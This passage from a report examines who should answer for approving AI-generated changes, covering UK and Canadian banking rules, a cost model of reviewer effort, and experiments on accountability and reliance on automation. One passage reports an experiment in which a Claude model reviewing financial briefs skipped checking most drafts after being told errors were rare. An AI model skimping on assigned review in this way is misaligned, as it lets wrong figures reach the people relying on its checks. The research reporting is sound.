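The penalty comes from what regulators call the duty of responsibility, in sections 66A and 66B of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The first section gives the power to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, and the second gives it to the PRA. Either can act against a person if four conditions hold:

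- The person was a senior manager of the firm.
- The firm broke a regulatory requirement during that time.
- The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
- The person did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it.

Suppose Hannah's bank is British, Sofia misses the error, and the bank lends too freely for a year. Martin, the chief risk officer, is the senior manager responsible for model risk. The PRA would have to identify a rule that the bank broke, because a bad loan isn't in itself a breach of regulation and SS1/23 sets out expectations rather than binding rules. The bank must have effective risk management systems, for example, but one coding error might not breach that requirement.

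If the PRA could show a breach, the case would depend on the last condition, the reasonable-steps test. Martin would have a strong defence if he had hired extra validators when AI tools increased the number of model changes, required them to test groups of customers separately, and followed up whenever reviews fell behind, and Sofia had simply made a one-off mistake. The Act doesn't require him to guarantee that every model is right.

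Suppose instead that the same coding error had occurred after the number of changes had tripled, Martin had refused to hire anyone, and he had ignored a report showing that validators were approving 30 changes a day. A regulator could then argue that any competent chief risk officer would have seen that the reviews had become nominal.

This gives the UK approach one advantage over the QP rules. A QP with too many batches has to ask someone else for more time or staff, while Martin can probably provide them or take the request to the board. A threat to him might improve Sofia's review by giving her fewer changes to read, even if it didn't make her more careful with each one. The disadvantage is that he can answer much of the case against him by pointing to policies, committees and training records, some of which he may have created mainly for that purpose.

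### Who has to prove what

The regulator has to prove that Martin failed to take reasonable steps.

The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 originally put the burden of proof on senior managers. After a breach in their area, they would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Banks and their lawyers called this the presumption of responsibility. Parliament replaced it in the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016, before it took effect.

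The reversal matters most when there are few records. Suppose Martin asked the right questions in meetings but nobody took minutes. Under the 2013 version he might have lost because he couldn't prove that he had asked them. The current law puts the burden of proof on the PRA, which might lose for the same lack of records. The old version would have made a sanction more likely, and so strengthened the first link between a penalty and better review. It would also have given managers a stronger reason to spend time documenting their diligence.

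A regulator that wins its case can impose a fine with no statutory maximum, publish a censure, or suspend or restrict the person's approval. It can also ban someone who is not fit and proper from working in regulated finance. FCA rules prevent a firm from paying an employee's FCA fine or insuring against it, so the manager can't pass on the fine as easily as a QP can pass on a claim for damages. The PRA has used its power to punish individuals, fining a former chief information officer of TSB after the bank's failed move to a new computer system, though it relied on a conduct rule rather than on this duty.

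Prison is a much less likely penalty. The 2013 Act made it a crime for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The manager must have known of the risk, and the conduct must have fallen far below what one could reasonably expect. A case over a flawed model for personal loans is unlikely to come close to meeting these conditions.

Hannah and Sofia are probably not senior managers, but they can still be personally liable. Most bank staff have to follow conduct rules, one of which requires due skill, care and diligence, and the regulators can fine people who break them. In principle, that includes a validator who approves a model without reading it.

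### Reforms in progress

HM Treasury (the finance ministry), the FCA and the PRA aim to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability. The Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out changes that the ministry had consulted on from July 2025.

The regulators could make some changes immediately. In April 2026, they published final rules for a first phase, most of which took effect on 24 April, according to the law blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists changes to criminal record checks, temporary cover for absent senior managers, and statements of responsibilities, among other things. *SM&CR Phase 1 Reform*, an online summary, describes the new deadlines for those statements as less onerous.

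Other changes need an Act of Parliament. The Treasury wants to repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators decide what to require. For some posts, firms would do their own checks and then notify the regulator of the appointment, instead of waiting for approval. These appointees would still be senior managers with the same obligations. The Treasury's list of planned changes does not include repealing the duty of responsibility.

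None of these changes is law yet. The government put the necessary provisions in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, according to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) page shows that the bill went from the House of Lords to the Commons on 15 September 2026 and was still there on 27 November.

On 22 October, the regulators opened consultations on a second phase. *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reported that they want to approve fewer senior managers in advance. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reported that some lawyers fear firms will appoint unsuitable people if they only have to notify the regulator.

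The proposals under consultation would also end the Certification Regime, which requires firms to certify every year that staff below senior manager level are fit and proper if their jobs could allow them to do significant harm. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) gives the FCA's estimate that the change would save firms £229.9 million a year.

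Complaints about the yearly certificate are relevant to any system of repeated signatures. Large firms told the HM Treasury consultation that they had to make thousands of individual assessments a year without clear benefit, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. These firms pay to comply with the rule, so they have an interest in calling it useless, and a small minority of respondents thought it strengthened accountability. A bank that asked someone to sign for every AI-made change would need far more signatures than the yearly certificate requires, and could expect them to become routine sooner.

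The reforms do not include special rules for AI. In October 2025, the PRA discussed with 21 firms how to apply SS1/23 to AI and machine learning, according to the law firm CMS. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the FCA is also relying on existing rules, including the senior managers regime, and had indicated that it would publish guidance on good and bad practice by the end of 2026.

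### Canada lets a department be the owner

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model in *Guideline E-23*. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to banks, insurers and trust companies.

Under the guideline, the model owner is the "unit(s) or individual(s)" responsible for coordinating a model's development, deployment, monitoring and paperwork. The reviewer and the approver can also be units, and the approver can be a committee. A Canadian bank could therefore list "Retail Credit Analytics" as the owner of Daniel's model. The model would then still have an owner when staff leave or are on holiday. But this is not named accountability, because a department can't be banned from working in finance as a person can.

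The owner explains why the bank needs a model change, an independent reviewer assesses it, and the approver decides whether the model can go into use. The approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if safeguards compensate for them, or if those involved justify using it anyway. OSFI expects the bank to record the owner, reviewer and approver of every model that carries more than negligible risk.

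OSFI also raises the problem that some AI models adjust their own settings while in use. If Daniel's model updated itself every night, it would change 365 times a year without anyone submitting a request. A person could approve limits on these changes, and the bank could stop the model if it crossed them, but there would be no separate release to sign.

### How the roles compare with a Qualified Person

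The person in a bank who most resembles a QP is the validator, not the model owner or the senior manager. Sofia has technical expertise, no stake in the launch and a duty to look for defects. However, she only gives an opinion, and someone else decides whether to use the model. A bank that wanted an equivalent of the QP would have to make her approval a condition of release and protect her if she refused. It might also have to accept more delays, since the committee could no longer overrule her when it thought her too cautious.

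| | Qualified Person | US model owner | UK senior manager for model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is signed | An entry in a register certifying the batch | Whatever the bank's policy requires | No certificate for each model; a statement of responsibilities describes the job |
| How often | Every batch | Set by the bank, typically for new models and material changes | Statement submitted on appointment and updated when responsibilities change |
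| Legal basis | EU directive and national law | The bank's own policy, informed by non-binding guidance | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and regulators' rules; SS1/23 adds expectations |
| Qualification | A relevant degree and practical experience | None set by the guidance | Fit and proper, but no set degree |
| Power to stop | Can refuse certification, which keeps the batch off the market | Depends on the bank; risk staff or a committee may have the final say | Usually has the seniority to restrict a model or escalate the problem |
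| Independence | Paid by the firm, but with professional duties to patients and regulators | Often none, since the owner's business may profit from the model | An executive of the firm; a chief risk officer is normally separate from the lending business |
| Sanction | Suspension or loss of professional standing; prosecution in some countries | Discipline by the employer; fines or a ban only under general banking law | Fine, censure, suspension or ban; prison only in extreme cases |

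## What theory predicts about personal penalties and review effort

Legal texts show what a signatory can lose, but not how much more they would read because of the threat. The small economic model below gives a rough idea. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and real signatories may be quite different.

### A model of one signatory

Suppose Owen approves AI-made changes to a payment company's software, and the law makes him personally liable for any serious defect he misses. Each change has a probability d of containing one. If he reads for t minutes, his chance of missing it is e^(−kt), where k measures how quickly he finds defects. As in the earlier formula, p is the chance that a missed defect leads to a penalty, and S is the size of that penalty. Each minute of reading costs him w, which covers the tedium and the other work he could be doing. His expected cost per change is:

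dpS × e^(−kt) + wt

He should keep reading for as long as another minute cuts the expected penalty by more than w. That stops being true at:

t* = (1/k) × ln(dpSk / w)

Let d = 1%, p = 10%, S = £500,000, k = 0.05 and w = £1. If Owen approves a change without reading it, he faces an expected penalty of £500. The first minute of reading cuts this by about £24. Each later minute cuts it by less, and after about 64 minutes, another minute would save him less than the £1 it costs. By then he catches 96% of defects.

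Doubling the penalty to £1 million adds only 14 minutes to his review, though it halves the share of defects he misses, from 4% to 2%. His manager could get the same 14 extra minutes by halving w, perhaps by no longer judging him on how many changes he clears. If clearer code or better tools doubled k, he would catch 98% of defects in 39 minutes.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses nearly the same model to study how much people should check AI drafts. The exponential curve comes from search theory and assumes that Owen searches steadily without knowing where the defect is. It overstates his chance of finding a defect if he doesn't understand the code, because he would then miss some defects however long he read. When Lijo tried other curves, the logarithmic rule failed, but a checker who expected fewer defects still never checked for longer. The model's predictions about whether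 review time rises or falls are therefore more trustworthy than its predictions of how many minutes Owen will spend.

Sixty-four minutes may not be the right amount either. Owen's expected penalty for each missed defect is £50,000. If the average defect does £50,000 of harm, his interest matches the public's. If it does only £5,000 of harm, 18 minutes would be enough and the other 46 would be wasted.

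### Two hundred changes a day

If Owen has to approve 200 changes in a 480-minute day, he has 2.4 minutes for each and catches about 11% of defects. Doubling the penalty would not change that share, but doubling k would raise it to 21%.

On average, two of the 200 changes contain a serious defect. Owen's expected penalty is about £89,000 a day, and he would face a penalty roughly once every six working days. Nobody would take that job at a normal salary if they believed the numbers. Real signatories have sometimes signed in bulk anyway, presumably because they thought p was tiny.

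If Owen has a real veto, as a QP does, he should hold back any change he has had only 2.4 minutes to review, because approving it costs him £443 in expected penalties. The exception is if his managers can penalise him more than that for refusing. The company would then have to hire more reviewers or make fewer changes. The penalty would improve review by slowing the flow of changes, even though it couldn't make Owen read any faster. It would also delay sound changes, which would make up about 99 in every 100 of those he held back.

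A signatory who cannot veto a release can ask his employer to cover any penalty, or he can leave, and his replacement may be worse. In *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a model of academic peer review, better AI makes it attractive to accept a review and let the machine do it, so less conscientious people who used to decline start accepting. A signatory's job could attract the same kind of people, especially those with little to lose.

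Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states that review can be substantive only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs fits within the reviewers' hours. If that workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore favours limiting how much work reaches reviewers. The paper also cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

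Naito writes mainly about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much the public submits. A software company can limit how much its own agents submit, although it would lose some of the speed it bought them for.

Owen could also spend his time on the changes that look most dangerous, which is sensible if he can recognise them but has limits. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers with a queue of AI drafts and finds that congestion makes their attention scarcer. In one example, risky drafts become more common, and the perceived risk at which the reviewer starts checking rises from about 0.11 to 0.33. A draft with a perceived risk of 0.2, which would have received some scrutiny before, now passes without any.

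### When defects become rare

If the AI improves and d falls from 1% to 0.1%, Owen's best reading time drops from 64 minutes to 18, and he catches 60% of defects instead of 96%. The share of changes that reach users with a defect stays at 1 in 2,500, because he cuts his reading by just enough to cancel out the improvement.

Once fewer than 1 in 2,500 changes are defective, Owen does best by putting no effort into review, and further improvements start to benefit users. Not reading could then be reasonable for everyone, if £50,000 is a fair price for the harm. But Owen would have to know that defects were that rare, and by Lijo's rule of thumb, he would need about 7,500 audited changes with no defects to be 95% confident of that.

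If Owen guesses that d is 0.1% when it is really 1%, he reads for 18 minutes and lets through ten times as many defects as he would if he knew the true rate. Lijo tested this mistake on an AI reviewer, a Claude model checking financial briefs in which 30% of the drafts had a planted error. When told that the rate was 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment is weak evidence about people, since the prompt gave the model its costs and it more or less did the arithmetic. It is more relevant to an engineer who relies on an AI reviewer.

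If d falls tenfold, a legislator would have to raise the penalty tenfold, to £5 million, to keep Owen reading for 64 minutes. More generally, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if a reviewer's pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, the payment needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as AI errors approach zero. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. They found that a firm might rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps reviewers alert, and that oversight is cheaper if people can tell which tasks the AI is likely to get wrong.

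Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors and paying reviewers to find them. Suppose only 1 change in 10,000 now has a natural defect, so the legal penalty alone would not give Owen enough reason to read at all. If his employer plants a bug in 1 change in 20 and pays him £1,000 for each one he finds, his best reading time rises to about 20 minutes, and he would also catch 64% of the natural defects.

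Planting bugs only works if they look like real ones, and before release someone has to remove any that Owen misses. It also doesn't give him more time if 200 changes are waiting. But an employer can do it without a change in the law, and Owen learns how well he is reviewing long before a customer loses money.

### Gatekeepers who can refuse

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) offers the classic justification for punishing someone like Owen for a defect he didn't create. It examines when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor mainly profit from it, but can disrupt it by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can disrupt a fraud by refusing to approve false accounts. The QP fits this description well.

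In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) notes that the success of gatekeeping depends on how easily wrongdoers can get around an honest gatekeeper. A team whose change Owen rejects may send it to a colleague who approves everything in ten seconds. If refusals leave no record, a severe penalty for Owen could lead teams to send their changes to whichever reviewer worries least.

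Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists other weaknesses. Gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and they depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to monitor. Tuch also thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to show that gatekeeper liability works better than punishing the wrongdoers or the firm directly. The comparison differs a little for AI-made changes because a coding agent has no money or career to lose. But a court could still hold the firm liable, or the person who chose to use the agent and decided how much checking it needed.

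Tuch discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that would require gatekeepers to report their suspicions to a regulator and give them immunity in return. Broad immunity would give a gatekeeper who has reported a suspicion less reason to keep investigating, while narrow immunity would offer little relief in return for the extra duty. Tuch supports the proposal despite these problems.

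A software version might suit Owen better than a duty to find every defect. He could report that his employer expects him to approve 200 changes a day, and he can confirm this without understanding any of the code.

### Limited wealth, indemnity and insurance

People can't pay more in damages than they own. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. The threat of paying $100,000 affects that person no more than the threat of paying $30,000. If Owen has £200,000, he will read for about 46 minutes instead of 64 and catch 90% of defects. Raising the damages to £5 million would not make him read for longer.

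Insurance and indemnity weaken the threat further. If Owen's employer agrees to pay everything above the first £20,000, his best reading time in the model is zero. Kraakman observes that well-capitalised firms invariably insure or indemnify their managers unless the law stops them.

An indemnity isn't always bad, because it moves the cost to the firm, which can hire more reviewers or slow down the agents. When Owen is overloaded, either would help more than frightening him. Kraakman also cites the argument that leaving liability with firms protects them from managers who are overcautious because they fear personal liability.

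However, the firm then has to find its own way to make Owen careful. Usually the worst it can do is dismiss him, which may be too mild a penalty if a defect could cost millions. Kraakman summarises an argument by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that the state should therefore sometimes fine or imprison employees even though their firm pays the damages. Employees would want higher wages to accept that risk, so Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the firm's liability to match.

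In Shavell's analysis, the effect of full insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful someone is. If it can, it charges careless people more, and compulsory full insurance leads people to take the right amount of care. If it can't, full insurance leaves them with no financial reason to take care. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion about rules that require people to have insurance before doing risky work.

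An insurer can't observe how carefully a reviewer thinks, but it could base the reviewer's premium on how many deliberately planted bugs they found last year. Insurance might then encourage more care than the threat of a legal penalty alone, because missing those bugs would raise the premium before anyone was harmed. Banning insurance would preserve the legal threat but might drive cautious people out of the job.

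### Fault and paperwork

So far, Owen has been liable for every defect he missed, however carefully he read. Lawyers call this strict liability. Under a fault rule, he would be liable only if he took less care than the law required. The reasonable-steps test for UK senior managers is a fault rule.

Shavell shows that a fault rule can make people of limited means take more care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, another minute of reading only makes a penalty slightly less likely, whereas under a fault rule Owen faces no penalty once he meets the legal standard. Suppose he has £200,000 and the standard is 64 minutes. Under strict liability he would read for 46 minutes, and his time and remaining risk would together cost him about £66. Under a fault rule he would read for the full 64 minutes, because that costs him £64 of time and leaves no risk of a penalty. If he had less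 than about £184,000, he would do better to read for less time than the standard requires and risk the penalty.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, shows that the ranking reverses when care costs money instead of effort. Owen's care is time and attention, so Shavell's version seems closer to his situation. Strict liability might produce more care from a small firm deciding whether to buy better testing equipment.

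A bigger difficulty is that a court or regulator can't observe 64 minutes of thought, only what Owen wrote down. Suppose he could pay the full £500,000 penalty, and a ten-minute memo describing a careful review would cut his chance of punishment from 10% to 1%. He would then minimise his expected cost by writing the memo and reading for only 18 minutes. That cost would fall from £84 to £48, but the share of defects he catches would fall from 96% to 60%, even though the file on each change would look better than before.

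Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that when only some parts of a job are easy to measure, strong incentives draw attention towards those parts. Their example is paying teachers by test scores, which could lead them to neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. They show that a fixed wage can be better than rewarding only what can be measured.

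Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest solutions. An employer can encourage a task by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it, so Owen's company could stop counting his approvals. It can also assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people, for example by having someone else compile the compliance file while Owen reads the code. Some paperwork is also useful in itself, since Owen may find a bug while explaining why a payment can't go through twice.

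A fault rule can also discourage the firm from keeping good records. Kraakman reports that C. Y. Cyrus Chu and Yingyi Qian pointed out that a firm liable only when its employee was negligent has a reason to withhold evidence of the negligence. Owen's employer could easily log how long he had each change open, but the log might make it lose a lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell would make the firm strictly liable and the employee liable only for negligence. That would reduce, though perhaps not eliminate, the firm's incentive to hide the log.

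### Many hands

Thompson (1980) described how hard it is to hold any one official morally responsible for a government decision that many people contributed to. The same is true of most software releases. One person writes the prompt, another chooses the tests, a third approves the change, and a fourth decides when it goes live.

In the model, sharing the blame weakens the incentive to review. Suppose several people review each change and share any penalty equally. If their reading simply adds up, two reviewers would spend about 50 minutes in total, less than the 64 Owen would spend alone. Ten reviewers would spend only 18 minutes in total, because each would bear a tenth of the penalty for a missed defect and could hope that another would find it.

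This supports naming one person. Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded, by a different argument, that each task should be the responsibility of just one agent. But in both arguments, reviewers are more or less interchangeable. A database expert and a payments expert may find different defects, and naming only one of them could waste what the other knows.

Securities law has a similar difficulty, since several lawyers, accountants and underwriters may work on one deal. *Multiple Gatekeepers* argues that each one's ability to prevent fraud depends on the others, and suggests reforms that would make them cooperate. A software company could likewise name one signatory and require the other reviewers to tell that person about any doubts.

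Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they caused and willed, and to consider their excuses. He objected to the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group. By his standard, Owen's name on a release doesn't settle whether he deserves blame. His approval helped cause the release, but if he had 2.4 minutes to read the change, he could fairly say he had no real chance of finding the defect.

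### Taking the blame for a machine

Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system, who absorbs the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish studied well-known accidents and their media coverage, and found that blame tended to fall on operators with only limited knowledge, capacity or control.

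*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to an employee who reviews 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans. The agent wrongly freezes some customers' accounts with the reviewer's approval. At 300 proposals a day, a reviewer as quick as Owen would have 1.6 minutes for each and would catch about 8% of defects. The book argues that the lender is still accountable for the accounts, and that the remedy is to fix the agent's reasoning instead of expecting the reviewer to catch its mistakes. No court had yet divided responsibility between a firm that uses an agent and the person who reviews its work.

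This is a strong objection to making Owen liable while he has 200 changes to approve and no power to refuse them. It is a much weaker objection to the QP rules, because a QP can refuse to certify. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the crumple zone from the responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the legal conditions for liability. Removing Owen's liability without making anyone else answerable could leave nobody facing a penalty.

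The same paper proposes that liability should fall on whoever was best placed to control the risk beforehand, with safe harbours for people who took proper care. In Owen's company, that is probably his manager, Judith, who decides how many reviewers to employ. If she faced the penalty and paid for reviewers from her own budget, a second reviewer would cost her £480 a day, raise the review time per change to 4.8 minutes and cut her expected penalty by about £10,000 a day. She should keep hiring until each change gets about 64 minutes, which would take 27 reviewers. She could also reduce the number of changes. But if the safe harbour required only a written policy on careful review, writing one would be cheaper for her than doing either.

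## Laboratory experiments on accountability and checking machines

In the economic model, Owen reads for longer when missing a defect would have worse consequences for him. To test whether real people do this, experimenters tell some participants that they will have to answer for their work, or pay them for accuracy, and then count the errors each group makes. Accountability helped in some of these experiments but made no significant difference to a group of professional pilots. When an AI's verdict stays on file, fear of blame may make people more likely to agree with it.

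### When accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many studies to ask when accountability reduces biases in people's thinking, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Lerner (2003) rejected two simple answers to the same question in favour of a framework with several factors. Hall (2015) cites studies that linked accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age.

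Timing should matter, because people can check more carefully only if they know beforehand that they will have to answer for the result. If they find out later, they can only defend what they have already done. A QP knows before opening the batch file, and so does a model owner whose name is in the bank's inventory. If a company looks for someone to hold responsible only after an incident, an engineer there may not know beforehand.

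When people know what their audience wants to hear, the easiest course is to say it. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information.

A QP answers to both inspectors and an employer. It is hard to guess what an inspector will ask about a particular batch, so the best preparation is to check it properly. But the employer obviously wants to sell the batch. Hannah, the model owner at the US bank, answers mainly to an employer that wants to lend.

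It also matters whether people are held accountable for how they worked or for how things turned out. Most batches and software changes are fine, so a reviewer judged only by outcomes will usually get away with not reading. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of the experiments, describes the benefits psychologists have found in process accountability and the blind spots in that research. People who are judged on process may follow the procedure without thinking, as Owen does when he writes a memo instead of reading the code.

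The QP rules focus on process, and in the UK poor oversight can count as misconduct even if the batch harms nobody. Model owners under the 2011 US guidance were accountable for how a model performed, which is closer to an outcome. A QP's position therefore fits these conditions better than a model owner's, though this doesn't prove that QPs read more carefully.

### Relying on an automated aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges and press a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events.

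Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed these wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always right.

They did this even though, on average, they underrated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes was evidently not enough to make them check it. The aid was still useful, raising correct responses from about 84 in 100 to 89, so an employer could sensibly want it and still worry that people had stopped noticing its mistakes.

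Accountability may help people who work with unreliable automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters made accountable. The result is encouraging but fragile because the groups were small, with only 13 students in each of the four if they were split evenly.

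Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also imposed accountability on professional pilots in a simulated modern cockpit, but it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their flying at work, and in a real aircraft their own lives depend on it, so a researcher's request to justify themselves may have added little. A later analysis of the data suggested that pilots' own sense of accountability mattered more. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or pilots who are already careful may be more likely to feel accountable.

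A QP with 15 years' experience is probably more like the pilots than the students. If so, a new penalty might have little effect on someone who already takes the job seriously. It could have more effect on an engineer who has never thought of clicking "approve" as a personal commitment.

### Small penalties for a wrong answer

More recent experiments use AI systems that answer questions in fluent prose. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would be a mistake.

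In three of the five experiments, the researchers also gave some participants a financial stake in being right. In one of these they reminded people of the stakes before every question, with these results:

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, stakes | 8% | 16% |

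People with money at stake asked the AI for fewer answers and got more questions right than AI users with no money at stake. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI, and far fewer of them admitted that they didn't know.

This also cost participants money. In an earlier experiment in the series, they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those with access to the AI answered 17% of questions correctly and declined 2%, so they lost about six cents a question on average. They could have avoided this loss by answering "I don't know" every time. They were also about twice as confident as people who faced the same stakes without the AI.

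A signatory's job includes admitting ignorance, whether they are a QP faced with an unfamiliar product or a reviewer who can't follow a change. These experiments suggest that people are much less likely to admit ignorance when a plausible answer is on the screen, even when admitting it would benefit them.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as an engineer may open a pull request and find the AI reviewer's comments already there. Stakes raised the share of correct answers only from 7% to 14%.

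Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied how accurate an AI was. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and financial incentives did not remove the pattern.

Hiding the AI's answer would have helped these participants more than paying them did. That wouldn't be true in most real reviews, because a good AI reviewer finds many bugs that people miss. An employer could instead ask engineers to write down their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

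### Feeling responsible

A legal penalty can make someone liable without making them feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied feelings of responsibility among 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants had seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. An AI left some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. The researchers designed the last emergency so that the drone would crash whatever the participant did.

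People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. Everyone could also have rejected every option, but participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

Owen is in a similar position if he can reject a change but nobody at the company expects him to. He may click "approve" without feeling that he has decided anything. But the people with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI had removed the dangerous options. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, not whether feeling responsible made them check more carefully.

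To measure checking, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, asked 1,261 managers in human resources and finance to review and sign off five documents with errors built in. Managers had 20 minutes, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. All of them received the same documents, but some were told that the documents came from an AI tool they had used, some from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and others from a human employee.

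On average, the label made no detectable difference. But it did affect the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. When these managers thought an AI employee had written the documents, the share of errors they caught was 7 percentage points lower than when they thought a tool had, a fall of about 16%. They assigned less accountability to themselves and more to the AI system. They also asked for additional review much more often, which could be sensible caution or a way of leaving the work to somebody else.

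One manager the researchers interviewed said of AI mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Wiles and colleagues suggest making a person ultimately responsible for each AI agent's work. Their experiment gives a reason to think this could help, but they didn't test it. The effect also needs to be replicated, because it comes from a preliminary draft and at most about 290 managers, divided among three labels.

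A trial now under way should provide more direct evidence. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, ask people to forecast demand for products with help from an AI. Some participants are responsible for the AI's errors, while others learn that a separate analytics team is. The main measure is how far people move towards the AI's advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

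Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has given the forecast a weight of 0.75. A further experiment will separate the effects of being liable for errors, having one's performance monitored and being able to challenge the AI. The trial is due to end in December 2027.

### An AI verdict on the patient's file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, studied a situation closer to that of a professional signatory. They asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide which patients needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

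The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they received verdicts that they thought came from an AI program. The researchers had made up the verdicts and deliberately made 12 of the 90 wrong. Four described a cancer as normal, and eight described a healthy patient as abnormal.

The researchers varied what they told the radiologists about these verdicts. In one session the verdicts would stay on file, and in another someone would delete them. In the final session they would stay on file, and the program also drew a box around anything suspicious. On the 12 X-rays with wrong verdicts, the radiologists made these errors:

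| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI verdict deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI verdict kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI verdict kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Seeing a wrong verdict from the AI had by far the largest effect. The researchers had told the radiologists that they would compare everyone's performance afterwards, so the participants expected colleagues to judge their accuracy, but the wrong verdicts still misled them. The study had no comparison group without this expectation, so the expectation may still have helped.

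Keeping the verdict on file seems to have made the radiologists slightly less accurate. The increase in false alarms was statistically significant, but it was only about two readings out of 40, because the researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the study. The increase in missed cancers was about one reading in 20 and could easily be due to chance. The box may have helped, but its session always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the X-rays three times.

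Bernstein and colleagues suggest that when an AI's finding is on record, agreeing with it looks legally safer. If a radiologist overrules a warning and the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can show the court that the AI detected the tumour and the radiologist dismissed it. If the radiologist accepts a false warning, the patient has an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

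Radiologists missed at least as many cancers when the machine's verdict stayed on file, which fits deference to the machine better than general caution, though the numbers are small. If fear of blame had only made them more cautious, they would have ordered more scans for everyone and missed fewer cancers.

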